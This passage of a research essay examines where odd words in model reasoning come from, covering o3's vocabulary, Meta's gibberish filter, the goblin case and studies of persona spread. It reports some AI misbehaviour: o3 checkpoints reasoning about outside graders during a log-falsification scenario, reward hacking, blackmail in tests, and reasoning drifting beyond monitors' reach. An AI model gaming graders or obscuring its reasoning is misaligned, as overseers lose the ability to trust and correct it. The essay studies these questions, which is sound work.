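A single sample of 1,000 successful rollouts is enough to tell the two predictions apart easily, because the random error in a share of 40% is only about 1.5 percentage points. Differences between training runs would be a bigger problem, particularly for versions that start near 50%, where chance early in training could push the word's share up or down. Several runs from each starting point would therefore be more informative than a larger sample from one run. Geodesic suggests repeated runs to find out how much the first few steps determine a model's final traits, and whether developers could discard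 runs that start badly.

The habit also has to be unrelated to how well the model does the task. If the fine-tuning examples with "goblin" came from a better programmer than the rest, the word would accompany good code and could spread because that code is rewarded. To avoid this, researchers could take a single set of examples and use a program to replace "bug" with "goblin" in a random selection of them. They would still need to check that rollouts with the word succeed as often as rollouts without it on the same problems, since unusual wording might disrupt the model's reasoning.

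Two further comparisons would help identify the cause of any change in the word's frequency. One would use random rewards, so the frequency could change only through chance and features of the algorithm such as clipping. The other would use rollouts sampled once from the starting model and stored. The word's share of the training text could not grow, so there would be no feedback loop. If the word spread as far with stored rollouts as with fresh ones, feedback would not be needed to explain the habit. This second comparison would be fairest early in training, because *DeepSeekMath* found that models learn less from stored samples later on.

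Geodesic also proposes giving the model a habit on one kind of task and then training it on another. A model might learn to write "goblin" when fixing code and then train only on mathematics. If it still used the word in code, the habit would have survived without any reward for the rollouts that contained it. If the word became more common in code, updates from mathematics must have carried over to code.

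## What word counts and training checkpoints show

Outside controlled experiments, researchers study odd words mainly by counting them, usually in a finished model's reasoning and occasionally in that of checkpoints from its training. OpenAI's o3 has received the most attention because its reasoning traces contain so many odd words, such as "marinade" and "illusions".

### Frequency ratios

To find o3's most overused words, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI compared its reasoning traces with general web text. For each word, they calculated

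$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\text{uses in the traces}\,/\,\text{all words in the traces}}{\text{uses in web text}\,/\,\text{all words in web text}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the word is as common in the model's output as on the web. Only a rare word can have a ratio in the thousands. "The", for example, makes up roughly 5% of written English, so its ratio could not exceed about 20 even if a model wrote nothing else.

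1a3orn reports a ratio of 8,344 for "marinade" when o3 answers science questions. How often a reader would see a word with that ratio depends on how rare the word is on the web.

| Frequency in web text | Highest possible ratio | Uses per million words at a ratio of 8,344 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 (such as "the") | 20 | Impossible |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | Impossible |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 8,344 |
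| 1 in 10 million | 10 million | 834 |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million | 83 |

A rare word can also have a large ratio by chance. If it appears once per 100 million words on the web, a single use in 100,000 words of reasoning gives a ratio of 1,000. A careful count therefore leaves out words the model used only a few times.

The ratios also depend on the comparison text. "Molar" would have a high ratio in anyone's answers to chemistry questions if the comparison were with general web text. The subject can't explain a high ratio for "marinade" in answers to physics questions, but a comparison with web text still doesn't show what effect reinforcement learning had. That would require counting the same words in the starting model's answers.

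1a3orn once suspected that the published excerpts were about the strangest in a thousand. After other writers pointed to the counts, including a ratio of up to 60,000 for "overshadow", 1a3orn agreed that the odd words are very common but still wanted to see more traces from dull tasks. If "overshadow" were scattered through a school arithmetic problem, it would look more like filler than it does in a test about deception.

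### Concealment and meaning

If a model used strange words to hide its reasoning, it should use them most where a person is likely to check. 1a3orn therefore compared the science questions with alignment tests, which examine whether a model will deceive or disobey people. On the alignment tests, o3 used "marinade" 6,943 times as often as the word appears on the web. It used the word about 20% more often on the science questions than on the alignment tests.

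This is good evidence against concealment as the cause of this particular habit. 1a3orn mentions that a model concealing something might use the word equally everywhere so that its use reveals nothing, but that would take remarkable consistency. The comparison does little to separate the remaining explanations, because a hitchhiker, a drifting word and a term in a more efficient language could all turn up on both kinds of task.

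The words' meanings are harder to measure. Schoen discussed them in *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about reading models' reasoning. Techno 之王 (2026) summarizes the conversation in *人类，越来越难理解AI* ("Humans find it harder and harder to understand AI"). "Craft", "vantage", "illusions", "disclaim" and "marinade" all became much more common during training. Schoen estimates that they have something close to their English meaning about a third of the time, and that their meaning is otherwise too vague to determine.

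"Craft" has the clearest role of the five. OpenAI's models write their reasoning in one channel and their answer in another, and o3 tends to use "craft" when it is about to switch to the answer, as in "let's craft message to final". The word marks a real step, so it does more than happen to appear in rewarded outputs. But "write" would presumably work just as well, and training may have reinforced "craft" instead by chance.

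Schoen's one-third figure is a single expert's impression. How clear a word is to a human reader may not predict whether it affects what the model writes next.

### o3 before its safety training

Checkpoints can show when a habit grew. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined a stretch of o3's reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. They tested successive checkpoints on five scenarios. In one scenario, the model runs a treatment plant and has to decide whether to falsify a log that shows a reading above the permitted limit.

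They then counted the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", and sorted the uses by what each word referred to. For example, "scoreboard" might refer to part of the scenario's story or to something outside the story that the model treats as its grader. The model rarely used any of the four words early in this stretch of training. Later it used them more often, and a larger share of the uses referred to something outside the story.

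In the treatment-plant scenario, reasoning about outside monitoring and grading became steadily more common while trace length stayed about the same, so longer traces don't seem to explain the increase. DeepSeek's chart of "wait" doesn't account for trace length.

The words may have become more common simply because their topic did, just as "wait" can become more common when a model does more of the good reasoning that comes with it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think reasoning about feedback is broadly useful for earning reward. If so, the words accompanied useful reasoning, and some of them may have been necessary for it.

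A remaining question is why the model settled on "watchers" rather than "graders" or "monitors". If all three words grew by the same factor, the topic would explain the change. If "watchers" displaced the others, the change would look more like the toy models in which the more common of two equally good options becomes even more common. Readers of 1a3orn's essay disagreed about whether the word is odd. Kenku heard religious language in it, while Raphael Roche thought its plain meaning was enough to explain it, since anyone made to write down their thoughts would consider that someone might read them.

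Across the five scenarios, the model wrote "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organization (Redwood Research), more often than "OpenAI". In one scenario, the rate reached about 0.35 uses per thousand tokens. The model had come to use the name as a loose general term. Its meaning varied but usually had to do with deception, evaluation or alignment.

Frequency ratios are a poor way to find changes like these. They easily pick out "disclaim" and "illusions", but "scoreboard" is an ordinary word, and the change was partly in its meaning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to read extensively by hand to notice such terms. A vocabulary can therefore change a lot without producing many outliers in a word count.

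### Where the repeated strings came from

The most famous examples of o3's language are long repetitions such as "disclaim disclaim illusions". Schoen at first attributed them entirely to reinforcement learning for capabilities. After reading traces from before the safety training, Schoen now thinks safety training was largely responsible.

The odd words already appeared in the early traces. One early trace in the discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* contains the phrase "But overshadow parted illusions", followed by fairly clear reasoning about how a typical model would score on the test. Another passage in the same trace begins with "But bigger vantage". Schoen did not find the extreme repetition in the early traces.

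OpenAI's safety training for o3 included deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Part of this method is supervised fine-tuning on reasoning text. That stage does not compare successful and failed rollouts, so it cannot make a repeated word more common because the word appeared in successful ones. The strange language of o3, the best-known example in language models, may therefore not come from on-policy feedback.

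It is unclear how fine-tuning could cause repetition. One guess is that the training texts contained some, perhaps because an earlier model wrote them. Another is that the new texts disturbed the model's habits enough to make it more likely to fall into loops.

Schoen drew this conclusion from reading traces, not from a published count, and the released o3 may differ from the early checkpoints in other ways. Schoen also cautions that the finding does not show that fine-tuning necessarily makes reasoning harder to read. Counting repeated strings immediately before and after that stage would test the conclusion directly.

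If Schoen is right, two of 1a3orn's hypotheses lose their main examples. 1a3orn illustrated the spandrel hypothesis with a trace that repeats "overshadows" and "disclaim" more than ten times, and the context-clearing hypothesis with the trace in which o3 writes that it is going insane. Either hypothesis could still explain the scattered odd words from before safety training, but context clearing fits them less well because it predicts large blocks of them.

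The finding also makes the word counts harder to interpret. A loop that repeats "disclaim" ten times adds ten to the total, so a frequency ratio for the released model mixes the effects of two training stages. The share of traces that contain a word at least once would better measure how widely the habit has spread.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without supervised fine-tuning, so the model's habits can come only from pretraining or reinforcement learning. The download page for DeepSeek-R1 lists "endless repetition, poor readability, and language mixing" among R1-Zero's problems. R1-Zero sometimes combined English and Chinese in a single reasoning trace.

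DeepSeek attributes the mixing to pretraining on several languages, especially those two. But in a separate experiment with a smaller model, mixing gradually worsened during reinforcement learning unless DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language.

The repetition is harder to interpret because it depends partly on how the program chooses each token. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that long-reasoning models repeat themselves more when the program always takes the most probable token instead of drawing at random. A comparison between checkpoints or two companies' models is fair only if the sampling settings match.

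DeepSeek did count some words throughout R1-Zero's training. Three people each suggested words that signal reflection, and DeepSeek merged them into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold over the run. As with "wait", the count is not adjusted for response length, which grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. If a response went from four of these words in 500 tokens to 24 in 5,000, the count would rise sixfold while the rate fell from 8 per thousand tokens to 4.8.

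None of the ten words would stand out in a comparison with web text, because several are too common to have a large ratio. R1-Zero's reflective vocabulary and o3's "marinade" are therefore different kinds of habit, and we can infer little about one from evidence about the other.

### Gibberish in Meta's Code World Model

Among training reports, Meta's account of its Code World Model, *CWM* (2025), comes closest to describing the proposed feedback loop. Gibberish declined early in training but could return once some successful rollouts contained it, especially in software engineering tasks, which take the model many steps.

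The early decline fits the mathematical prediction that text becomes rarer when it lowers the chance of success. The later increase requires either a run of lucky successes or a change in what the gibberish accompanies. Both are more likely to matter in long tasks because all the tokens in a rollout share one advantage, and a software engineering rollout can have up to 128 turns and 131,000 tokens.

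Meta's recipe also left more room for odd tokens by using no KL penalty and raising the upper clipping limit from the usual 1.2 to 1.25. Meta didn't test whether either choice contributed to the gibberish.

To stop the increase, Meta rejected every rollout that contained a token meeting two conditions:

1. The token was rare. Meta's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, numbered roughly from common to rare, and the filter considered only those numbered above 100,000.
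2. The model had given that token a very low probability when it wrote it. The limit was

$$\log p<-\log(128{,}256)-2$$

which works out at about one in 950,000. That is roughly a seventh of the probability the token would have if the model chose from its whole vocabulary at random. When a model has a clear idea of what comes next, a program almost never draws such a token, so its appearance suggests that the model's choices have become nearly random.

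The filter stopped any growth in gibberish, and it worked better than filters based only on a token's probability and position. This supports Meta's explanation, because gibberish removed from the training texts can't be reinforced. It is also one of the few cases of a developer intervening in the loop during a large training run. But *CWM* reports the result in one sentence, without a chart or the size of the effect, and the filter discards failed rollouts as well as successful ones.

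Meta's filter can catch odd text when it first appears, but it would probably miss a token habit that training has already made normal. Once a model gives "marinade" a 1% chance at some point in its reasoning, the word is thousands of times too probable for the filter to reject. The evidence is therefore about near-random tokens, and a stable favorite word could behave differently.

### Whether drift is the default

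Schoen argues that models' reasoning will drift if developers reward only outcomes and take no countermeasures. Schoen expects words to shift in meaning until people can no longer rely on a reasoning trace to reveal misbehavior, much as someone's hurried phone notes can become unreadable to everyone else. The argument doesn't require models to invent a new language or repeat themselves endlessly. As evidence, Schoen cites o3's checkpoints, R1-Zero and the Code World Model, which come from three different companies.

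The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist thinks o3 is the exception, and that the reasoning of Gemini, Grok, Qwen, Kimi and many other models is much closer to ordinary English, although some of them are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning. Even o3's traces from before safety training seem harder to read than R1-Zero's. nostalgebraist accepts that Meta's report shows reinforcement learning can reinforce gibberish, but points out that this doesn't explain why some models are so much more readable than others. On this view, the reward does little to determine the style of reasoning, which depends on the starting model and details of the setup.

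*CWM* shows how much such details can matter. Meta had fine-tuned its model on reasoning traces from several sources, including datasets that rely on DeepSeek-R1. In early experiments with reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model started with long traces and improved slowly. Meta then replaced the markers around the reasoning with new ones that the model did not associate with the fine-tuning texts. The responses became shorter, entropy at the start of training was higher, and the final model performed significantly better.

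1a3orn mainly attributes the odd words to the texts a model learns from before reinforcement learning begins. Developers often train a new model on reasoning written by an older one, and if that reasoning contains odd words, the new model will probably pick them up. If GPT-5 picked up o3's vocabulary this way, it shouldn't count as a second, independent case of drift.

1a3orn also examined DeepSeek V3.2, whose training included a penalty for length. Late in a long trace, the model writes tersely, leaving out verbs and spaces, and in puzzles with animal names it shortens "Dog" to "Dg". This shorthand hardly saves any tokens, so it seems unlikely to be the beginning of a more efficient language. "Dg" takes two tokens while "Dog" takes one, and one shorthand passage takes 92 tokens, compared with 89 when the names are written out.

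Another clue is a spelling mistake in one trace, where a model wrote the Chinese for "don't know either" with the wrong final character. The wrong character is pronounced the same as the right one, and people make this kind of mistake when they type Chinese phonetically. A model doesn't type, so the mistake most likely came from human text that it learned to imitate.

These observations are persuasive evidence of where the shorthand came from. They are weaker evidence of why the model uses it so much, because 1a3orn compared early and late parts of finished traces rather than early and late checkpoints. Reinforcement learning could have taken a style that was rare in pretraining and made it common.

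Language mixing shows no steady trend across newer OpenAI models. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from 2026, includes Apollo Research's count of reasoning tokens in non-Latin scripts. They made up 0.016% of the total for GPT-5, 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2, and 0.55% for GPT-5.3-Codex. The foreign words usually made sense in their English sentences, and they were more frequent when the reasoning had become repetitive.

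OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (late 2026) measured how several training stages affect models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning and to control what their reasoning looks like. Models that were better at predicting text after pretraining could do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could both increase models' control over their reasoning. OpenAI expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve.

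Neither measure counts odd words, but when a model needs less written reasoning, more of what it writes can be vestigial. The effect of model-written data also fits 1a3orn's emphasis on what comes before reinforcement learning.

### The problem of undisclosed training

Schoen's view is hard to test because developers seldom disclose everything they do to a model's reasoning. Someone who holds it can count strange traces as evidence of drift and still attribute readable ones to undisclosed countermeasures. nostalgebraist asks what observation could count against the view, and notes that the best-documented case of training on o3's reasoning apparently made it less readable. Schoen replies that different kinds of training on reasoning have different effects. Supervised fine-tuning may have caused o3's repetition, while rewarding a model for helpful-looking reasoning would tend to make the text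 look normal.

Undisclosed influences are possible, and a developer may not know about them. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several incidents in which Anthropic's training unintentionally acted on its models' reasoning text. Redwood Research warns that later models could partly inherit the effects if Anthropic used the earlier models' reasoning to start their training. Readable reasoning in a Claude model is therefore weak evidence about what happens without countermeasures.

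For the same reason, the readable models on nostalgebraist's list don't refute Schoen, but they show that models with readable reasoning can perform very well, whatever made that reasoning readable.

Comparisons within a single training run avoid most of this problem, because the researcher can see what changed between checkpoints. They are good evidence that some of o3's vocabulary shifted in use and meaning before safety training. They can't show that such shifts happen by default, since o3 is one model from one company.

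A more decisive study would start from several open base models with documented training data, apply the same outcome-only reinforcement learning to each, and release the checkpoints. Researchers would count how often words appear per thousand tokens and ask readers who don't know which checkpoint each trace came from to judge what the words mean. If Schoen is right, word meanings should shift increasingly in most runs. If nostalgebraist is right, the results should differ greatly between starting models and setups. If 1a3orn is right, the strangest reasoning should come from the models whose earlier training texts contained the strangest reasoning.

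## The "goblin" case and how habits pass from model to model

Word counts and checkpoints can show when a word spread but rarely why. For "goblin", OpenAI could also examine the reward, the training rollouts and the next model's fine-tuning data.

### OpenAI's investigation

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

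Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4 a few months later. A new analysis found them concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Its system prompt, an instruction the model reads before the conversation, told the model to be a playful mentor and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Their rate of goblin mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT.

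The system prompt explains part of this difference, since a model told to be playful will write more whimsical metaphors. But mentions of goblins had also become more common from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. It used Codex, its coding tool, to compare reinforcement learning rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts on the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the rollouts with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

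OpenAI then tracked how often the words appeared during training. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, even though the reward applied only with it. OpenAI also searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many texts containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become tics too, but most uses of "frog" were appropriate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

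### Whether "goblin" was a hitchhiker

In 1a3orn's spandrel hypothesis, the odd word has no influence on the score. By OpenAI's account, "goblin" raised the score, so it does not fully fit the hypothesis. But the higher score did not reflect a benefit to users, because creature metaphors earned the reward for the playful style OpenAI wanted whether or not they suited the conversation. One "little goblin" might be charming, OpenAI says, but the habit became hard to miss.

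The audit doesn't fully settle whether the word "goblin" itself earned reward, because it compares different rollouts. A response with a goblin in it may also have more jokes and livelier examples. If the reward model was responding to those, "goblin" spread only because it tends to appear in playful responses. One could test this by replacing "goblin" with "glitch" in the same responses and scoring them again. If the scores fell, the word itself was earning reward. OpenAI's explanation is still more likely, partly because the habit included a whole family of creatures, which is expected from a reward for creature metaphors and harder to explain as an accident involving a single word.

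OpenAI does not explain why the model first wrote about goblins, but a reward can only strengthen a word that the model already writes sometimes. Readers of *Goblin Mode 24 Hours Later*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, suggest that the habit came from technical writing. "Gremlin" is an old technical term for a mysterious fault, and an early Unix manual describes a gnome deep in the system who gathers the characters a user types. A model trained on such texts would have had some tendency to mention small creatures when explaining software, even before any reward favored them.

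### How the habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

The Nerdy reward did not encourage "goblin" in ordinary conversations, so the word's growth there was a side effect of training on other conversations. Its use grew by equal proportions with and without the Nerdy prompt. If training raises a rare word's log-odds by the same amount under every prompt, its probability grows by about the same factor under each. OpenAI's result therefore looks like a change in one general tendency to mention goblins, to which the Nerdy prompt adds a large boost.

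*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of spread in a controlled setting. The researchers had a language model answer a wide range of questions and always include the word "goblin", then fine-tuned small open models on the answers. Every example in a run had the same system prompt. They then measured how often each fine-tuned model mentioned goblins under that prompt and under others. The difference between the two rates, in percentage points, shows how closely the habit is tied to its training prompt.

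The habit spread widely when the model learned it under some prompts, such as "You are a helpful assistant", but under others it mostly stayed confined to the prompt used in training. Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behavior under every prompt, and that a habit spreads when training changes this persona. To test this, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state before fine-tuning. The test covered 15 prompts, four habits and two models, for a total of 120 runs. The farther a prompt moved the model from its default state, the more the habit stayed confined to that prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

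They also looked for the habit inside the network. While a fine-tuned model read its input, they replaced its internal activity at certain tokens with that of the original model, to see whether it would stop mentioning goblins. For habits that had stayed narrow, the replacement worked best at the system prompt. For the widespread habit from the helpful-assistant prompt, it worked best at the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's reply, which are the same in every conversation.

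Earlier training also affected the gap between prompts. When Zhao and colleagues first taught a model the goblin habit with no system prompt and then taught it again under another prompt, the gap averaged 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 without the earlier training. The model had probably begun to mention goblins everywhere before the second round, so the small gap is not very surprising. A cleaner experiment left goblins out of the first round and instead taught the model to respond to web text under a playful prompt as it would with no prompt. The gap for goblins then fell only from 61.9 to 51.3 points, although the same training nearly eliminated the gap for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a task's scoring.

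A gap of about 60 points under a playful prompt can be consistent with OpenAI's finding that the habit spread, because the two studies measure different things. Suppose 10% of Nerdy responses mention a goblin, and the rate elsewhere is 78 times lower, at 0.13%. If both rates triple, to 30% and 0.39%, the habit has spread in equal proportion, while the gap between the prompts has grown from about 10 points to about 30.

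### Two feedback loops

OpenAI describes a five-step loop. Training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded examples contain a distinctive word, and the word appears more often in rollouts. OpenAI then uses rollouts for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to write the word.

This description combines two loops that run at very different speeds. On-policy reinforcement learning can make a word more likely at every update. Reusing outputs has an effect only when a developer assembles new fine-tuning data, perhaps once per training stage or once per model, but it can carry a habit into a model whose own rewards never favored that habit.

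| Observation | On-policy loop within a run | Reuse of outputs for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The Nerdy reward scored creature words higher in 76.2% of datasets | Shows why updates would favor the words | Could also affect which outputs OpenAI kept |
| Mentions rose during training under the Nerdy prompt | Fits the loop | Not needed to explain the rise |
| Mentions rose in nearly equal proportion without the prompt | Shows that updates carried over between prompts | Puts more goblins into ordinary outputs that OpenAI might reuse |
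| GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data had many goblins and gremlins | No direct bearing | Shows that the material for the loop was there |
| GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 did | Possible if the old reward was still in use | Fits the loop but does not isolate it |

There is good evidence for the on-policy loop, but OpenAI did not test how much the feedback added to the reward's own effect. A reward that favors a word will make it more common even when a model trains on a fixed set of stored rollouts.

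GPT-5.5 is the main evidence for reuse, but that evidence is ambiguous. OpenAI never released the model with the Nerdy personality, but began training it before finding the cause of the habit, so the reward that favored goblins may have been part of its training. Counting goblin mentions just after supervised fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning would show how much each stage contributed.

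Reusing a model's outputs as training data makes a word more common only if something favors texts that contain it, because a model that imitates a set of texts perfectly will use the word as often as the texts do. Suppose 2% of a model's outputs mention a goblin, and a developer keeps 60% of those but only 50% of the others. The word then appears in 2.4% of the fine-tuning data. If each new model copies its data exactly and the developer selects in the same way, the share reaches 4.8% after five generations. With no preference in the selection, it stays at 2%.

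The mix of sources can have a larger effect. If 5% of the fine-tuning texts came from Nerdy rollouts, which mentioned goblins 78 times as often as usual, the whole set would mention them nearly five times as often as ordinary outputs do. A model that learned from these texts without the Nerdy prompt attached would pick up part of the Nerdy habit as its normal style. This could explain why GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, though OpenAI hasn't reported which texts contained the mentions.

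### What the remedies achieved

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins and gremlins less often afterward. Based on the earlier shares, total mentions would fall by about two-thirds if former Nerdy users received responses with the ordinary rate of goblins. The remaining third would continue because the model itself had not changed.

For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered out training data with creature words. These measures address the causes, but they came too late for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's April account includes no figures for any model that began training afterward.

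When employees noticed GPT-5.5 mentioning goblins in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction against it. Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* (2026) reported on the instruction before OpenAI had explained it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* (2026) quotes the instruction, which prohibits talking about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Gizmodo also described logs from Barron Roth, a Google employee, in which an agent running on GPT-5.5 wrote "goblin" several times in one day.

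An instruction can suppress a habit without removing it. Zhao and colleagues saw this happen with a more serious habit. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept every harmful request, then told it in the system prompt to refuse them. It still accepted 26.2%, while the original model accepted none. For users who want the goblins back, OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction against them.

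Whether such a habit shows up depends heavily on context. *Goblin Mode 24 Hours Later* describes short tests of five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, with ten attempts at each question. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time when asked for a creature starting with G, and never mentioned goblins when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. When asked for a favorite word starting with G and ending with N, GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times out of ten, and no other model chose it often.

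The post treats these results as evidence that the goblins did not come from training on human preferences, and suggests that a coding persona sometimes brings them out. The first claim is less well supported than the second. OpenAI's reward favored metaphors in playful explanations, and a one-word answer has no room for a metaphor. Ten attempts are also too few to detect an occasional habit. If 5% of answers mentioned a goblin, ten answers would contain none about 60% of the time. The persona claim has some support from one reader, who had asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humor and reported goblins in every other turn of a conversation.

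### Odd words in successive models

The odd vocabulary of o3 has also reappeared in later OpenAI models. A commenter on *The Unintelligibility is Ours*, an essay about models' reasoning traces, points to excerpts published by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contain "marinade" and "illusions". Two published GPT-5.2 traces do not contain o3's odd words, although the commenter thought the reasoning still resembled o3's.

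In the same discussion, 1a3orn guesses that OpenAI saved time by training the GPT-5 models largely on o3's traces, or by using those traces to prepare the models for reinforcement learning. That would explain why such particular words came back. GPT-5 could also be o3 with further training, in which case it would have kept the words without learning them from text. Or the models might share a base model that already favoured these words, and reinforcement learning could have strengthened the habit separately in each one. Word counts from the base model and each later stage would distinguish these possibilities, but OpenAI has not published them.

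In some of its traces, GPT-5 writes a pair of quotation marks where a word should be, a habit readers had not seen in o3's traces. A model can inherit part of its vocabulary from an earlier one and develop other habits during its own training.

The commenter wondered why OpenAI wouldn't remove the strange traces before reusing them. They suggested that OpenAI may have tried, but that almost every o3 transcript contains something odd, so there was no clean set to keep. 1a3orn guessed that OpenAI filtered lightly and was wary of filtering heavily.

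Models can inherit plain language in the same way. nostalgebraist notes that, according to Anthropic, its models from Claude 4.5 onwards had no direct reinforcement learning on their reasoning text, but learned from the traces of earlier models that did have it. Redwood Research warned about this route.

### What Gemini models learn from fine-tuning

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) tests how much of a finished model's behavior is already present before reinforcement learning. The researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining, gave them Gemini's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and nothing else, and compared them with the released models.

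The two sets of models scored similarly. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmful and harmless requests, and cheating when asked to make a program run faster. The team also used other models to look for various behaviors in responses to 50,000 anonymized user prompts. Google DeepMind had not expected the result and warns against extending it to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini.

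One reader of Google DeepMind's post asked how much of the behavior came from pretraining. The comparison can't show this because both sets of models had the same pretraining. Another reader suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be too weak for its absence to make much difference. A company that relied on it more heavily could get a different result.

None of these tests counted odd words, and reinforcement learning could alter a model's vocabulary without changing its refusal rate. For token habits, the experiment mainly shows that researchers need to examine the fine-tuned model before attributing anything in the released model to reinforcement learning.

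### Why removing examples often fails

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026) reports that removing the fine-tuning examples that show a habit is a surprisingly ineffective way to prevent it. The team studied three Gemini behaviors: doubting that the year was really 2026 when summarizing documents from that year, using blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario, and expressing negative emotion after a user repeatedly said that the model was wrong.

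To find the source, the team varied the teacher model, which writes answers for another model to imitate. They took 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on different sets of answers to them. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers that came with the Olmo data, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote another set.

Gemini 3 Flash kept its doubts about the date and its tendency to blackmail when it learned from Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not when it learned from the original Olmo answers. The prompts were the same each time, so the difference came from the answers. Students generally scored higher when their teachers did, but they doubted the date less than their teachers and blackmailed more. Negative emotion, however, fell when the team switched to the Olmo prompts, whichever teacher wrote the answers.

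The team then looked for the examples responsible for each behavior. For date confusion, they selected the 734 prompts where either set of answers mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where either set involved roleplay. The results were similar for both.

| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Does the student show the behavior? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo data | Yes |
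| Olmo data | Gemini's | No |
| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini's | Yes, almost as much as before |

Replacing the answers worked, but dropping the prompts did not. Google DeepMind suggests that when a developer removes the clearest examples of a behavior, the model can still learn it from related behavior in the remaining data. The researchers could not tell whether the filter missed milder examples or the model inferred from the rest of the data what kind of assistant it was supposed to be.

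Fine-tuning pushes a model only towards its examples, which helps explain the difference. Dropping an answer that doubts the date just removes one push towards doubt, while replacing it with an answer that accepts the date also adds a push towards acceptance, on the kind of prompt where the behavior appears.

This is relevant to OpenAI's filter, although a word is easier to find than a tendency to blackmail. A text search will find every "goblin" but not the playful style that produced the word, and the raccoons and pigeons in GPT-5.5's data suggest that another creature could easily take the goblin's place. A filter for many creatures would also catch legitimate uses, including most mentions of frogs. Google DeepMind's results suggest having a different model answer the same prompts, which would show the new model how to be playful without goblins. Neither company has reported testing this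 on a single word.

Another remedy, used by Zhao and colleagues, is a training penalty that keeps the model close to a reference persona, so that a habit learned under one prompt doesn't spread to others. In reinforcement learning, the penalty reduced reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, while the model kept its gains in accuracy. A similar penalty might have confined the goblin habit to Nerdy conversations, but it would not have helped once Nerdy outputs were in the fine-tuning data for ordinary conversations.

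### How inheritance can look like amplification

Suppose a base model mentions goblins in one response in 10,000. Its developer fine-tunes it on the outputs of an older model that mentions them in one response in 100, and the new model picks up that rate. Reinforcement learning then leaves the rate unchanged. As with "I" in DeepSeek-R1, someone who compares only the finished model with the base model might attribute the hundredfold increase to reinforcement learning. Measuring the rate after fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning begins, would prevent this mistake.

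Even that count can mislead if the new model inherits a link between a word and a style of reasoning. If it learns from the older model to write "marinade" mainly in careful solutions, reinforcement learning will make the word more frequent by making such solutions more common, as in the earlier "wait" example.

A habit that a new model learned entirely from fine-tuning may still have begun in an older model's reinforcement learning, as OpenAI thinks the goblins did. Google DeepMind similarly says that once a teacher model has acquired a behavior, for example through reinforcement learning, passing it on to later models is easier. Finding where a habit started therefore requires records of which model wrote each fine-tuning text and what rewards that model was trained on, and developers seldom publish either.

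## Tests of whether the words help the model

Tracing a word to its source does not show whether the model needs it. The obvious test is to remove the word and see whether the answers get worse. But any such test also leaves the model with less familiar text, which alone could make it less accurate, as Biddulph argued about the loan model.

A drop in accuracy after removing the words is therefore hard to interpret. Finding no drop is more informative, because unfamiliar text should lower accuracy if it has any effect.

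The result also depends on what replaces the words. Gibberish could be better than writing nothing and still be worse than plain English.

| Claim about the words | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
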